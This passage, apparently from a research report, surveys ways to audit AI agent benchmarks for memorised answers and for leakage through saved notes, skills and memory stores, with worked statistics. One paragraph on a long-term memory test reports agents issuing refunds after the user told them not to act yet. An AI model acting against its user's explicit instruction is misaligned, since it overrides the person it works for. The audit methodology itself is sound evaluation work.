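An auditor can detect a model that answers from memory by changing a task so that the published answer becomes wrong. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) does this with simulated laboratories based on public records of real problems. It changes the hidden cause of the problem but keeps the agent's briefing word for word the same. The agent has to run experiments to find the new cause, while a model that relies on the original record will report the old one.

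In the benchmark's closed-book runs, where models had no tools, Claude Opus 5.5 recalled the published conclusion in none of 52 cases and derived the answer without data in two. Claude Fable 5.2 recalled one conclusion. On many tasks, however, what the models already knew gave them part of the answer.

In the billing task, the auditor could alter the program so that it handles tax correctly but rounds too early when applying a discount, and write a matching bug report. An agent that moves the rounding after the tax anyway is probably repeating the maintainers' fix. If an agent fails in some other way, the altered task may just be harder. An agent that passes didn't need the original answer, though the model may still have memorised it.

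### Code that matches the reference

Agents that write long programs may reproduce passages of code from training. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) looked for such passages in the work of agents asked to build and train three biological AI tools. Two of the tools have public code: ProteinMPNN, which designs protein sequences, and RFdiffusion3, which generates protein structures. The third is a closed-source tool for designing molecules. The agents could install packages but had no other internet access. They received either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing the tool. Four models each made three attempts for every combination of tool and text, for a total of 72 attempts.

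Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the transcripts for details that the agent could not have taken from the material it received. It found clear evidence of recall in seven attempts and suggestive evidence in another 17. Of these 24 attempts, 17 were on ProteinMPNN, including all seven clear cases. ProteinMPNN dates from 2022 and is the oldest and most widely copied of the three tools, so its code probably appears most often in models' training data.

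For the two open-source tools, the researchers also measured how much of each agent's code matched the original. They counted only exact matches of at least 25 tokens, the small units they split the code into. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average overlap, 6.3%, when it built ProteinMPNN from the abstract. Kimi K3 had 2.7% with the full paper, and no model had more than 0.3% on RFdiffusion3.

Higher overlap didn't come with higher scores. With the full paper, Opus 5's overlap fell to 1.6%, but its versions of ProteinMPNN averaged 109.5% of the released tool's result, up from 101.0% with only the abstract. Copied passages therefore probably don't explain its best results, although a few remembered lines could matter more than their length suggests.

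Muthupandiyan and colleagues describe their findings as moderate evidence consistent with memorisation of ProteinMPNN and little evidence for the other two tools. They don't claim to know how much memorisation contributed to the scores. The judge was weaker than most of the models it assessed. It flagged more attempts when the agent had the full paper (14 of 36) than when it had only the abstract (10 of 36), so some of the details it flagged as recall may have come from the paper. The overlap measure misses code that the agent remembered but wrote differently. It would also be of little use for the billing task, where the whole fix may be shorter than 25 tokens and two programmers could easily write the same line.

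A judge also can't rely on the agent to say that it recognises a task. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) asked agents to explain how parts of a language model work, and compared their explanations with published ones. Claude showed signs of remembering one well-known result but did not say that it recognised the task. GPT-5, which judged the explanations, showed signs of remembering the same result. On other tasks, Claude could often infer explanations close to the published ones because there were few plausible options, so an agent may match a published explanation without remembering it or relying on experiments.

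### Notes that have become part of the model

Stripping the context removes an agent's notes, but an operator may already have trained the model on work that used them. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents*, studied a common way of doing this. A model first solves tasks with a skill's written instructions in its context. The operator then removes the instructions from the records of successful attempts and trains the same model on those records. The model learns to act as it did with the skill, without loading it.

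The researchers trained two small Qwen models on simulated household tasks, online shopping and grid puzzles, with guidance called "skills" in their context. They then tested the models on separate tasks without the skills. The agent still cited skills in 12.2–46.0% of the test transcripts, depending on the model and the type of task. One agent began a search with "According to the skills, I should first locate the desklamp". The untrained models made such references in at most 1.5% of transcripts.

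The smaller model had also retained the content of the skill. Before training, it passed 39.4% of the household tasks without the skill and 67.5% with the skill in its context. After training, it passed 83.9% without the skill. Practice on the tasks explains only part of this improvement. When the researchers trained the model on 773 successful attempts made without the skill, it reached 54.7%, compared with 82.5% after training on the same number made with the skill.

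An auditor could misread such an agent in two ways. If it cites a guide, the auditor may think the stripping failed, and can check the full text that the harness sent to the model to see whether the guide was there. If the agent cites nothing, the auditor may conclude that it had no guidance. Liu and colleagues removed most of the references by excluding the sentences that contained them from training, and the agents passed about as many tasks as before. On the shopping tasks, the share of the smaller model's transcripts with a reference fell from 46.0% to 3.4%. Further training that rewarded success did not reliably remove the references, because an agent can succeed whether or not the guide it cites exists.

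These skills were general procedures, so the study doesn't show that a model would retain the fix for a particular bug. But if the operator has trained the billing agent on last week's sessions, the agent may know what was in last week's notes even when its memory store is empty. The auditor should ask what the operator trained the model on and, if possible, repeat the blocked runs with the version from before that training.

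### Partial recall

A model may remember too little to answer in a closed-book run but enough to make the task easier once it has tools. Suppose it remembers only that the billing fix was in a file called `invoice.py`. Without access to the program, it can't write the fix, so the auditor records no recall. In a blocked run, it opens that file first, finds the rounding error and passes. The overlap test doesn't detect the recall either, because the agent wrote the fix itself. GPT-5.2 had this kind of partial memory of the `edit_only` parameter.

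The auditor can look for partial recall by scoring the parts of each closed-book answer separately, as Jiang and colleagues did with files and functions. The auditor can also let the agent keep its tools but change details the model might remember, for example by renaming the files and functions in the billing program and moving the faulty code. If the agent searches for `invoice.py` when nothing in the task mentions that file, it is recalling the name from training.

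Renaming can also make the program harder to understand, so a lower score does not by itself show recall. The auditor can make the same kinds of changes to tasks from after the model's training cutoff. If the score falls by 20 percentage points on the old tasks and by five on the new ones, about 15 points of the fall may be due to lost recall, provided that the changes add the same difficulty to both sets. This estimate leaves out any recall that the renaming did not disrupt. For example, a model that remembers that the program rounds before it adds tax can still use that knowledge after the file is renamed.

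## When earlier summaries carry the answer to the same task

In the two-by-two example, when the solution files were blocked, the agent had eight more passes with its notes than without them. Those extra passes are evidence that the agent learned a method only if the notes didn't contain another copy of the fixes.

Even a short summary of an earlier attempt can contain the answer. It drops the failed commands and long test outputs but will probably keep the details that solved the task, such as the file to open, the value to return or the commands to run. When a fix moves a single function call, one sentence can describe the whole fix. If that sentence describes the change in words, a search for the distinctive line of code won't find it.

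*RMA* (2026), a system of agents for research mathematics, was tested on problems with publicly available solutions. A human reviewer rejected any web source that contained, reproduced, summarised or directly pointed to a known solution. Another control stopped the system from retrieving its own or an earlier run's solution from disk. By the same standard, an auditor should treat a summary of the fix the same way as the fix itself.

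Agents also refer to their notes often. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) studied web agents with a memory system that saves a few short lessons from every task. Agents explicitly mentioned a retrieved lesson in over 95% of tasks with Gemini models and over 75% with GPT models. A mention doesn't prove that the lesson changed the result, but it does make a summary that evaluators forgot to remove more likely to give an agent the answer than a file they forgot to remove.

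An agent can even complete the task in an earlier session. In early trials of *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), a test of long-term memory, agents issued refunds in sessions where the user had told them not to act yet. Later sessions then passed because the refund already existed. The test now counts a success only if the check goes from failing to passing during the session. For the billing task, the auditor can run the hidden tests just before each session to confirm that they still fail.

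### Sorting a summary line by line

An auditor can find the answers in a set of notes by checking whether each line would help on a different task or only on this one. *SkillsBench* (2026), which measures how much written skills help agents, sets similar rules for skill writers. A skill must explain how to approach a class of tasks, and it must not contain task-specific filenames, constants, expected outputs, references to particular tests or the exact commands that solve a task. An AI agent checks each submission for leaks, and *SkillsBench* rejects tasks that fail.

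Suppose last week's summary of the billing task has ten lines. Two other tasks concern a rounding error in the refund module and a payroll program that deducts contributions in the wrong order.

| | Line in the summary | Would it help on a different task? | In a blocked run of the billing task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `make test` runs the tests. | Yes, on any bug in this program | Keep |
| 2 | The bug is in `invoice.py`. | No | Remove |
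| 3 | Reproduce the bug on a one-item invoice before editing. | Yes, on most billing bugs | Keep |
| 4 | The program rounds before it adds tax. | No, this is the diagnosis | Remove |
| 5 | If a total is slightly off, check the order of operations. | Yes, on both | Remove, but save for tests on new tasks |
| 6 | Move the second `round(` after the tax, run the tests and submit. | No, this is the patch as a recipe | Remove |
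| 7 | Invoice 1047 should come to 83.19. | No, this is an expected output | Remove |
| 8 | Python's `round` sends exact halves to the nearest even number. | Yes, in any Python program that rounds | Keep |
| 9 | The hidden tests include a credit note. | No | Remove |
| 10 | Rounding up instead of down did not work. | No, but it rules out a wrong fix | Remove |

Line 5 is hard to label. It is good general advice, but the agent chose to record the advice that solves this bug. The line would be a strong hint in a rerun of the same task, but a learned method if the agent were working on the payroll program. The auditor therefore can't label a line without knowing which task comes next.

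Lines that are harmless on their own can also hint at the answer when read together. To check for this, the auditor can give a model the remaining lines and the bug report, but not the program, and ask for the fix. If the model's response includes a detail that it couldn't produce from the report alone, the notes still reveal something about the fix.

Some memory systems already store summaries of past tasks separately from more general skills. *APEx* (2026), a system for research questions, saves a summary of each solved question and condenses these summaries into one skill document per category. An auditor could remove the summaries and keep the skill documents, but would still have to read them, since they can contain details from the summaries.

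### Skills distilled from an agent's own run

In *EvoClawBench*, Peng, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents benefit from skills they write after attempting a task. Their suite has 100 tasks, such as transforming data files or reviewing code for security flaws, and most tasks contain five to ten related sub-problems. The agent first attempts a task without skills. In a separate session, the same model receives a file about that attempt and writes one or more skills. The agent then attempts the same task in a fresh session, with the same input files, using those skills. The harness records a violation if the agent changes a skill during this session.

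The file that the model summarises contains the task prompt, the expected behaviour, the grading criteria, the grade, previews of the output files and a summary of the transcript. The model is prompted to produce skills that would help a later agent solve the same task. The procedure does not separate methods from answers, so a higher score on the second attempt could come from either.

The researchers ran five models in two harnesses, OpenClaw and nanobot, once per condition. The scores are averages over the 100 tasks and one simple test task.

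| Harness | Model | Without skills | With skills from its first run | Skills written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nanobot | GPT-5.4 | 96.13% | 96.17% | 100 |
| nanobot | MiniMax-M2.7 | 90.97% | 94.50% | 99 |
| nanobot | GPT-5.4 mini | 88.71% | 89.77% | 82 |
| nanobot | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 77.77% | 0.99% | 0 |
| nanobot | Qwen3.6-Plus | 56.45% | 54.33% | 39 |
| OpenClaw | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.99% | 0.00% | 0 |
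| OpenClaw | Qwen3.6-Plus | 19.16% | 19.12% | 22 |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.4 mini | 19.11% | 19.36% | 20 |
| OpenClaw | MiniMax-M2.7 | 18.88% | 19.10% | 20 |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.4 | 18.63% | 1.14% | 0 |

The largest gain was 3.5 percentage points, surprisingly little for an agent repeating the same task with notes that could draw on the grading details. GPT-5.4 had almost no room to improve in nanobot. Peng and colleagues also designed the tasks to resist copying by making agents reconcile conflicting and outdated records. The skills may still have contained answers, but whatever they contained helped little here.

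Three scores collapsed, and in all three cases the model had written no skills. Misleading advice in a skill can't explain those results, so something else in the procedure probably failed.

Peng and colleagues describe how a skill can mislead an agent. It may preserve an accidental assumption from the first run, direct the agent to the wrong pattern in the input files, or lead it to skip a check that the second run still needs. A summary can therefore be too specific even for a repeat of the same task.

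A small follow-up on four tasks shows how easily an auditor could credit a gain to the wrong cause. Skills that the agent had written before attempting the task raised the average score by 4.05 points, but an empty skill raised it by 19.84 and an irrelevant one by 1.52. Each figure comes from a single run, and Peng and colleagues attribute such gains partly to the reuse prompt, the fresh context and chance. *PAST-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for personal agents, also warns that later scores can improve for reasons other than the saved notes. An auditor who compares runs with and without notes should add a third condition with irrelevant notes of the same length.

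Peng and colleagues measure whether an agent can distil something useful for the task it has just attempted. They state that their design does not test transfer to unseen related tasks.

### What a skill may keep

*SKILLREVISE* (2026) has the same problem because it repairs each skill on the task that later counts towards the score. GPT-5.5 writes a skill, an agent attempts the task with it, and GPT-5.5 rewrites the skill using the test results. This repeats for up to three rounds, stopping early if the agent passes. With GPT-5.5 as the agent, it passed 53 of 86 *SkillsBench* tasks, up from 31 without a skill. Some of this gain may come from extra attempts, since the agent could pass with any of four versions of the skill but had only one try without a skill.

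The system may use everything it sees during a repair, including file names and error messages. Its leak rules apply to what remains in the skill afterwards:

| Type of leak | What the skill must not keep | What it may keep |
|---|---|---|
| Task answers | Final answers, exact patches, copied solution steps | Format checks and a general order of work |
| Identifiers | Fixed paths, file names and constants | Instructions for finding them during the task |
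| Facts about the tests | Hidden tests, expected outputs, guessed thresholds | Checks of the format or tolerance, and when to rerun them |
| Overfitted repairs | A procedure that fits only this task | A rule that also works with other files and values |
| Stored principles | Task facts copied into long-term memory | A repair principle with conditions for its use |

In one example of a repair under these rules, the agent had to update a table embedded in a slide. With the first skill, it corrupted an unrelated exchange rate, changing 0.127 to an invalid value. The revised skill includes instructions to record the cells before editing, change only the target cell and compare the rest afterwards. These instructions would help with any embedded spreadsheet.

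The researchers checked a sample of the final skills, revision records and stored principles by hand and found no direct answer leakage. They acknowledge that the audit cannot prove that every discarded draft was clean, and that feedback from visible tests can still encourage overfitting. They don't report the sample size, so the clean result doesn't show how rare leakage is. The drafts needed checking because 54 of 208 diagnoses flagged a skill as too specific.

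*SKILLREVISE* also gave GPT-5.5's skills to four other models, on 57 tasks where GPT-5.5 had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.7 went from 16 passes to 33, and the other three improved by between three and 13 passes. The researchers take this as a sign of reusable procedural knowledge. But stored answers could also explain the gains, because the system had repaired the skills on these same tasks. The hand audit is the only evidence against that explanation.

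### Automatic leak checks

Reading every note by hand becomes impractical when agents write hundreds of them. *MetaShare* (Bhutani, Gupta et al., 2026) automated part of this work for agents that improve by rewriting their own code. The system records each change an agent makes and how the agent's score moved. Every ten generations, a language model reviews these records and suggests kinds of change that are missing from them. The reviewer isn't supposed to know which tasks the agents are solving, because if it did, its suggestions could pass on information about the test.

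Before the review, a program goes through the added lines of code and replaces task names, benchmark names, programming languages, file extensions and ratios such as 4/10 with the word DOMAIN. A second check searches the reviewer's suggestions for the same material. If it finds any, the reviewer gets one more try. If the new suggestions also fail, the system discards them. This check looks only for distinctive task names, those with a hyphen or at least 12 characters, so that it doesn't reject ordinary words.

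Bhutani and colleagues later searched all 34 sets of suggestions for the 60 task names from Polyglot, a coding benchmark. The only matches were "counter" and "accumulate", which appeared in ordinary phrases. A search of 812 records from the Polyglot runs found no task names.

These results are good evidence that task names didn't get through, but a list of names can't detect a solution such as "Round after adding the tax", which contains none of the blocked words. The list of task names covers only Polyglot, and the other four domains use fixed lists of general terms. Bhutani and colleagues consider this sufficient because the reviewer sees changes to the agents' code and no task data. That reasoning fails if an agent writes a task detail into its own code. They also acknowledge not validating the language model that classifies and describes each change, and they call the reviewer "a leakage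 control, not a safety control".

*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) uses three scripts to search an agent's starting files for tuned parameter values, high-precision numbers from answer keys, the names of winning methods, and anything that could reconstruct the held-out test data. The agent then works through 15 sessions, with the project's version history as its only memory. An auditor using such scripts to check notes should rerun them before every session, since each session can add new material.

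Another approach is to stop the agent from retrieving notes on the same task, whatever they contain. *FocusMem* (2026), a memory system for agents that operate graphical interfaces, excludes any earlier record that matches the current task's identifier, its annotated instance or its instruction template. The template is the instruction with the details left blank, so "find the price of a red kettle" and "find the price of a blue lamp" would match. This avoids having to judge individual lines, but it removes legitimate lessons from similar tasks and can't block an answer that has been copied into a general note.

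### Altering a note to see if the agent follows it

Even if a note contains the answer, the agent may work out the fix without using it. The auditor can test this by changing the note. *ReplayLens* (2026) ran this test on 24 bug-fixing tasks with GPT-6 Astra as the agent. Each task had twelve candidate patches and a history of four earlier attempts with their test results. The researchers reassigned the results so that patches in the history were listed with other patches' results.

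The agent's first choice of patch changed in 60.4% of cases, but its final submission changed in only 16.7%. The average score on hidden tests fell from 1.000 to 0.875. When the researchers moved each patch together with its score, or only renamed the patches, the final submissions stayed the same. The agent used the recorded results at first but usually recovered, presumably because it could apply patches and see what happened.

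In the billing task, the auditor could change the note on line 6 of the summary so that it names the wrong `round(` to move. If the agent moves that `round(` and submits the result, it was copying. If it tries the move, sees the tests fail and finds the right `round(`, it didn't depend on the note for its final answer, though the true note might have saved it time. Some agents may check a note only when it looks wrong, so a correct answer after a false note doesn't prove that the agent ignored the true one.

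### Solutions that the operator wrote

No published audit appears to have withheld operator-written solutions and then checked whether the agent's earlier summaries still contained them. The closest designs each cover part of this. In the memory comparison planned by Dong and colleagues, every task has a reference solution that the agent never sees, along with values derived from it. *RMA* blocks solutions from earlier runs but does not measure what they would have contributed. The audit in the optimisation study by Lu and colleagues did not determine whether an exposed task had spread through summaries.

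An operator could run the missing audit by comparing two sets of summaries. For each of the 40 tasks, one agent would work with access to the operator's solution and another without it, and each would write a summary. Fresh agents would then attempt the tasks with the solution files blocked, using one set of summaries, the other set or none. Suppose they pass 26 tasks with the summaries written with access, 20 with those written without it and 18 with no summaries. Six of the eight extra passes would then depend on the first agent's access to the solution.

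Those six passes wouldn't prove that the summaries contained answers, because an agent that has read a good solution may also explain the method better. The auditor can tell leaked answers from better explanations by removing the lines that contain answers from both sets of summaries and repeating the runs. A difference of six passes on 40 tasks could also easily be noise in a single set of runs.

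### When remembering the answer is useful

Outside an evaluation, an operator usually wants the agent to remember earlier work. If a faulty update brings back a billing bug, an agent that looks up last week's fix saves time and money. *When Does Memory Help?* tests this ability. The user establishes a fact in one session, and a later session requires the fact without stating it, so the agent should recall the stored value.

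*Magnolia* (2026), an agent for computational chemistry with a lasting memory, makes a similar case. Its developers replayed four tasks from their own projects with the memory on and off. They based the answer keys on material in the memory store, which the agent could look up when memory was on. The comparison fairly tests whether the agent uses the project's earlier findings, but it doesn't measure skill at chemistry. The developers also found that the agent repeated errors in the store and that correcting the store corrected the later work, so remembered answers need checking even when they are useful.

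We can't tell from the score alone what the agent remembered. In *RSIAgent* (2026), an agent's score on repairing a presentation rose from 0.40 to 0.80 when the agent could read records of an earlier failure and an earlier success. On a video-editing task, the same system read notes on how to operate the editing program. Those notes could help with almost any video, while the records from the presentation task might help only with presentations that have the same fault.

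Remembered answers become a problem when someone reports them as general skill. The operator can truthfully report that the agent passed 26 of the 40 bug-fixing tasks with notes from earlier attempts at the same tasks, and 18 without them. Customers whose bugs are already in the notes may care most about the first result. But that result is weak evidence of how well the agent would work on a different program, so the operator would have to test it with the notes on tasks it has never seen.

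## Testing whether notes help on new tasks

Almost any advice might raise an agent's score on new tasks, so a higher score alone doesn't show that the agent has learned a method. The auditor also needs dummy notes to compare with the real ones, and tasks on which the notes shouldn't help.

### Frozen notes and three kinds of new task

The auditor first freezes the notes, so that every run starts from the same copy and nothing the agent writes during the test changes it. The auditor could then give the billing agent three kinds of task. The first is a reshuffled version of the original, in which the program still rounds before it adds tax, but the files and functions have new names and the faulty line has moved. The second is a related task with the same kind of mistake in a different program, such as the payroll program that deducts contributions in the wrong order. The third is a control,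 an unrelated task of similar difficulty. A good choice is the same payroll program with a bug that has nothing to do with order, such as reading the wrong column of a staff table. A gain on the reshuffled version is near transfer and a gain on the related task is far transfer, with many degrees in between.

The control matters because notes often contain advice that helps with any bug, such as reproducing it before editing. The transfer effect is the gain on related tasks minus the gain on controls:

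$$\text{transfer effect} = (R_{\text{notes}} - R_{\text{placebo}}) - (C_{\text{notes}} - C_{\text{placebo}})$$

*R* and *C* are the pass rates on related and control tasks. The placebo is a set of notes with the same length and layout as the real ones but only generic advice. It accounts for the effect of a longer prompt, which can be large. In the small follow-up to EvoClawBench, an empty skill raised scores more than a real one. Many studies compare the notes with no notes instead of a placebo.

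Suppose the agent passes 24 of 40 related tasks with its notes and 16 with the placebo. On 40 control tasks, it passes 21 with its notes and 19 with the placebo. The gains are 0.20 and 0.05, so the transfer effect is 0.15. If the agent passed 11 related tasks only with the notes and three only with the placebo, the paired formula from the access audit gives the first gain a standard error of 0.088. If those counts are six and four for the controls, the second gain has a standard error of 0.079. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 0.118, and the 95% interval runs from −0.08 to 0.38. The notes helped on the related tasks, but 80 tasks are too few to show that they helped more there than on the controls.

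The auditor should report the gains on related tasks and on controls alongside the transfer effect. The effect can be positive even when the notes don't improve performance on related tasks, because it is also positive if they only make the agent worse on controls.

### One mechanism in two simulated worlds

*UNSATZ* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) reports a comparison close to this design. Its agents investigate simulated systems, or worlds, such as an ecosystem with two populations. An agent chooses experiments within a limited budget and writes a short program of equations to describe the world. Separate software fits the coefficients, and hidden tests check whether the program predicts what happens under new conditions. A generator creates each world from a private seed, so a model can't have seen that world in training.

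A transfer problem has three worlds. The generator creates part of an equation, called the mechanism, and builds it into the first world and a related world. In the related world, the mechanism acts on different variables and the surrounding equations are different. The control world is identical to the related world except that another expression replaces the mechanism.

One agent investigates the first world. A fresh instance then receives the first agent's final program, but not the fitted coefficients, the data or the conversation, and investigates the other two worlds. Other instances start with no program or with the true program of the first world. Nine models worked on four transfer problems, for 36 studies in total. In one study the first agent submitted no program, so the comparison between starting with an agent's own program and starting with none covers only 35.

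| Starting point | Related worlds solved | Control worlds solved |
|---|---|---|
| No program | 4 of 35 | 1 of 35 |
| The program from the agent's first investigation | 6 of 35 | 0 of 35 |
| The true program of the first world | 10 of 36 | 2 of 36 |

For the agents' own programs, the gain is 2/35 on the related worlds and −1/35 on the controls, so the transfer effect is 3/35, or about 0.09. A third of that effect comes from the one control world that an agent solved without a program but not with one.

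These results are weak evidence about whether the programs help. Claude Fable 5.1 solved two more related worlds with its own programs than without, Muse Spark 1.3 solved one more, Kimi K3 solved one fewer, and the other six models had the same totals. So at least three results improved and at least one got worse. Even in the most favourable case, where those were the only changes, McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.63. The 35 studies also cover only four problems, and all ten solves in the first two rows came from two of them.

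Ji and colleagues found a clearer result when they separated correct programs from wrong ones. A correct program helped, mainly in worlds where its mechanism was present. In the six studies where the agent had solved the first world, agents given its program solved the related world five times, and agents starting fresh solved it twice. In the other 29 studies, the counts were one and two. Across all related-world runs, agents with a correct program solved 15 of 42, and agents without one solved 5 of 64 (p = 0.002). On the control worlds, the counts were 2 of 42 and 1 of 64.

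However, in 36 of those 42 runs the researchers supplied the true program, which is in effect the reference solution to the first world. Giving agents that program would spoil a rerun of the first world, but it is legitimate help on the related one. The pooled result shows that agents can use a correct description of one system to investigate another. It is much weaker evidence of whether they can produce such a description themselves, which they did in only six of the first worlds.

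### The same rules with new details

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested a much shorter step in *Learn2Play Bench*. They wrote 20 text games with invented rules, some of which contradict common sense. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. A model has to learn these rules by playing, because it can't have learned them in training.

In ten of the games, the menus, characters or layouts change between episodes while the rules stay the same. For comparison, agents also played a single instance of each of these games ten times. The researchers call this the control, although it repeats the same task rather than using an unrelated one. They measure the learning slope, which is the average number of points an agent gains per episode on a scale where 100 is a reference score for the game. The table gives the slopes for Claude Opus 5 with different kinds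 of notes.

| What the agent kept from earlier episodes | Same instance | New instances |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.49 | −0.41 |
| Complete records of actions and feedback | 3.76 | 2.88 |
| Short lessons from each episode (Reflexion) | 3.33 | 2.70 |
| Reusable reasoning lessons (ReasoningBank) | 2.48 | 2.09 |
| A guiding prompt and program, revised after each episode (EvoTest) | 1.92 | 1.07 |
| Workflows from successful episodes only (Agent Workflow Memory) | −0.11 | 0.26 |

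Without notes, scores didn't rise in either version, so the later instances weren't easier. With complete records, the agent's slope was 4.25 points steeper than without notes on the repeated instance and 3.29 points steeper on new ones. About three quarters of the benefit therefore remained on new instances.

Improvement on a repeated task poorly predicted improvement on new ones. In a comparison of seven models in one harness, Claude Sonnet 5 had the steepest learning slope on the repeated instance (4.90) but the second lowest on new instances (2.23). Claude Opus 5's slope fell only from 4.10 to 3.51. Qwen 3.8 Max learned slightly faster on new instances (3.57 against 3.16), but with three trials per game, a difference that small may be chance.

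Individual runs suggest why some agents lose so much. In a game called Poisoner, the agent chooses dishes for a king whose tastes stay fixed while the menu changes. GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on the menu at every banquet in three of its five episodes, even though the king had both accepted and rejected dishes in that position. It carried forward a policy, recorded in its notes, of always choosing the same position, which didn't help once the menu changed. Claude Opus 5 compared the accepted and rejected dishes, worked out which features the king required, and repeatedly scored 100 by applying that rule to new menus in later episodes.

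Li and colleagues let agents add to their notes throughout, so the slopes reflect both new learning and the use of what the agents had already learned. They also didn't test the notes on unrelated games, so they can't rule out that the agents had only learned to experiment more carefully, which might have helped on any game.

"Held-out" tasks can also be close to the training tasks. In *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Reddy, 2026), an agent based on GPT-5 mini saved records of 100 tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as heating an egg and putting it on a counter. The agent then attempted 50 new tasks with the memory frozen. It solved 47 to 49 of them, depending on the rule for choosing which records to keep, compared with 39 without memory. It also took 10 to 12 steps on average with memory, compared with 21 without.

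The new tasks came from the same distribution as the old ones. Depending on the memory version, between 26% and 45% of the records the agent retrieved described a success on the same task, or on the same type of task with the same object or destination. The comparison therefore tests near transfer, and some of the new tasks were little more than repeats. Reddy ran this comparison once. It had no placebo or unrelated control, so part of the gain may come from having worked examples of any kind in the prompt.

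The gain is also less certain than its reported p-values of below 0.001 imply. In a paired test of passes and failures, 47 passes against 39 can give a p-value as low as 0.008, and only if memory turned eight failures into passes and no pass into a failure. For 49 against 39, the lowest possible value is 0.002, so the gain is still unlikely to be chance.

### Placebos and mismatched notes

In *When Do Prompt-Side Agent Playbooks Transfer?* (2026), Lin, Sun and Zhang used both a placebo and mismatched notes. A playbook is about a page of instructions that the operator adds to the agent's prompt. A stronger model wrote each playbook from an agent's failed and mixed attempts. The researchers then checked the playbook on the original kind of task and froze it. Most of their tests used TAU2-Bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline, a shop or a phone company.

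They wrote nine playbooks, one for each combination of three model sizes and three businesses, and tried each with all three models in all three businesses. The other two businesses serve as controls. Each playbook's text is the same in every business, so its length can't explain a difference. The transfer effect, as defined by the formula, was small. On average, a playbook raised the pass rate by 1.72 percentage points more in its own business than in the other two (interval 0.25 to 2.97, p = 0.035).

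One possible reason is that the playbooks contain general advice. Under the retail playbook that Lin and colleagues print in full, the agent must identify the customer, read the relevant records before changing anything, ask for confirmation and make one change at a time. These rules would suit an airline just as well. Subtracting the gain in other businesses leaves out the value of such advice, which an operator may still care about.

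The average also hides large differences between individual cases. The researchers compared 135 combinations of playbook, model and business, including tests on other model families. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, only one combination had a clear effect: a telecom playbook written from a mid-sized model's attempts raised a smaller model's pass rate on telecom tasks by 9.7 points. The researchers note that the other 134 may still have real effects that their data can't detect.

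For three combinations, they also wrote a placebo with the same length, sections and checklist style, but without the procedures, tool names or rules about the order of actions.

| Playbook and tasks | No playbook | Placebo | Playbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail playbook, retail tasks | 55.2% | 57.1% | 62.6% |
| Telecom playbook, airline tasks | 15.6% | 14.4% | 8.7% |
| Airline playbook, retail tasks | 72.4% | 70.7% | 60.8% |

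The placebos changed the pass rate by less than two points, so the playbooks' content caused the help or harm. The researchers picked these combinations because the playbooks had shown large effects there, so the effects in the last column are probably larger than those of a typical playbook.

On one airline task, the pass rate fell from 62% to 12% when agents had the telecom playbook. The customer asks about a booking and then complains about a delay. Agents without the playbook usually passed by only looking up information. Agents with it often sent the customer a compensation certificate, which suited telecom complaints but made the airline's records wrong.

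Playbooks did better in ALFWorld, but the gains depended on the settings. When the models always chose their most likely next word, the largest gain was 23.6 points, for Qwen3-32B in unfamiliar rooms. Under this setting, the same playbook raised the score of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, by 6.9 points in familiar rooms, but it lowered that score by 16.0 points when the researchers allowed a little randomness. A transfer test therefore supports a claim only about the model and settings that the auditor used.

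### Failures that come back

Notes can help on new tasks only if those tasks contain a problem the notes solve. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied a memory built from an agent's failures. One model read the records of failed tasks and proposed repairs, which were accepted only if they passed a fixed check on other tasks. The researchers used 16 of the retail tasks in TAU2-Bench for the repairs and 12 for the check, and kept the remaining 86 for the final test.

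The agent passed 54.1% of the attempts at those 86 tasks with the initial, empty memory. It gained between 9.0 and 17.4 points with most of the improved versions, but only 3.8 points with one version, whose interval included zero. The records showed that a fault had prevented that version's memory from reaching the agent during the test, so it served as an accidental placebo. An auditor should log whether the agent received its notes, because without that log the researchers could have concluded that the memory contained nothing useful.

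They also ran the initial memory twice without changes. The average difference between the two runs was zero, but its interval ranged from −7.0 to 7.3 points. Even with 86 tasks and four attempts at each, the test could easily miss a gain of five points.

By contrast, two memories built from airline failures produced no clear gain when the researchers tested them on 25 and 29 new airline tasks. Yu and colleagues say they had already used up the airline tasks with repairable failures to build and check the memories, so the remaining tasks had little left to repair. This is plausible, because the agent already passed 73% and 81% of them with the initial memory. But the comparison can't separate this explanation from the small size of the sets or the fact that the memory was active on only about half of the tasks.

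The retail gains also came from more than written advice. The memory includes a tracker of unfinished goals and checks that mark a goal as done only when a tool confirms it. In a separate test on all 114 retail tasks, the agent passed 58.1% without the memory, 60.1% with only the written skills, 82.0% with only the tracker and its checks, and 83.6% with everything. Without the memory, the agent made no change to the shop's records in 42% of the conversations that required one. The tracker helped mainly by fixing this failure. An auditor testing a memory system should therefore test the notes and the surrounding software separately, because gains from the software may otherwise be credited to the notes.

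To check directly whether notes help where a failure recurs, the auditor could run the new tasks without notes, sort the failures by cause, and predict which ones the notes should repair. The comparison should then use fresh runs with and without notes, so that a task that first failed by chance and later passed isn't counted as a repair.

### Notes that lower the score

Even notes from the same kind of task can hurt an agent's performance. *MIRIX-2.0* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three memory systems against an agent without memory on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to buy a product that matches a description. Each system learned from about 40 tasks. The researchers then froze its memory and tested the agent three times on 134 new household tasks in ALFWorld and 140 new purchases in WebShop. The table gives the mean pass rate for GPT-6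 Luna and the standard deviation across the three runs.

| Memory | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4% ± 0.7 | 31.9% ± 1.8 |
| ReasoningBank | 66.9% ± 2.8 | 25.7% ± 3.8 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 73.6% ± 1.9 | 36.0% ± 4.3 |
| MIRIX-2.0 | 76.4% ± 6.2 | 37.4% ± 2.1 |

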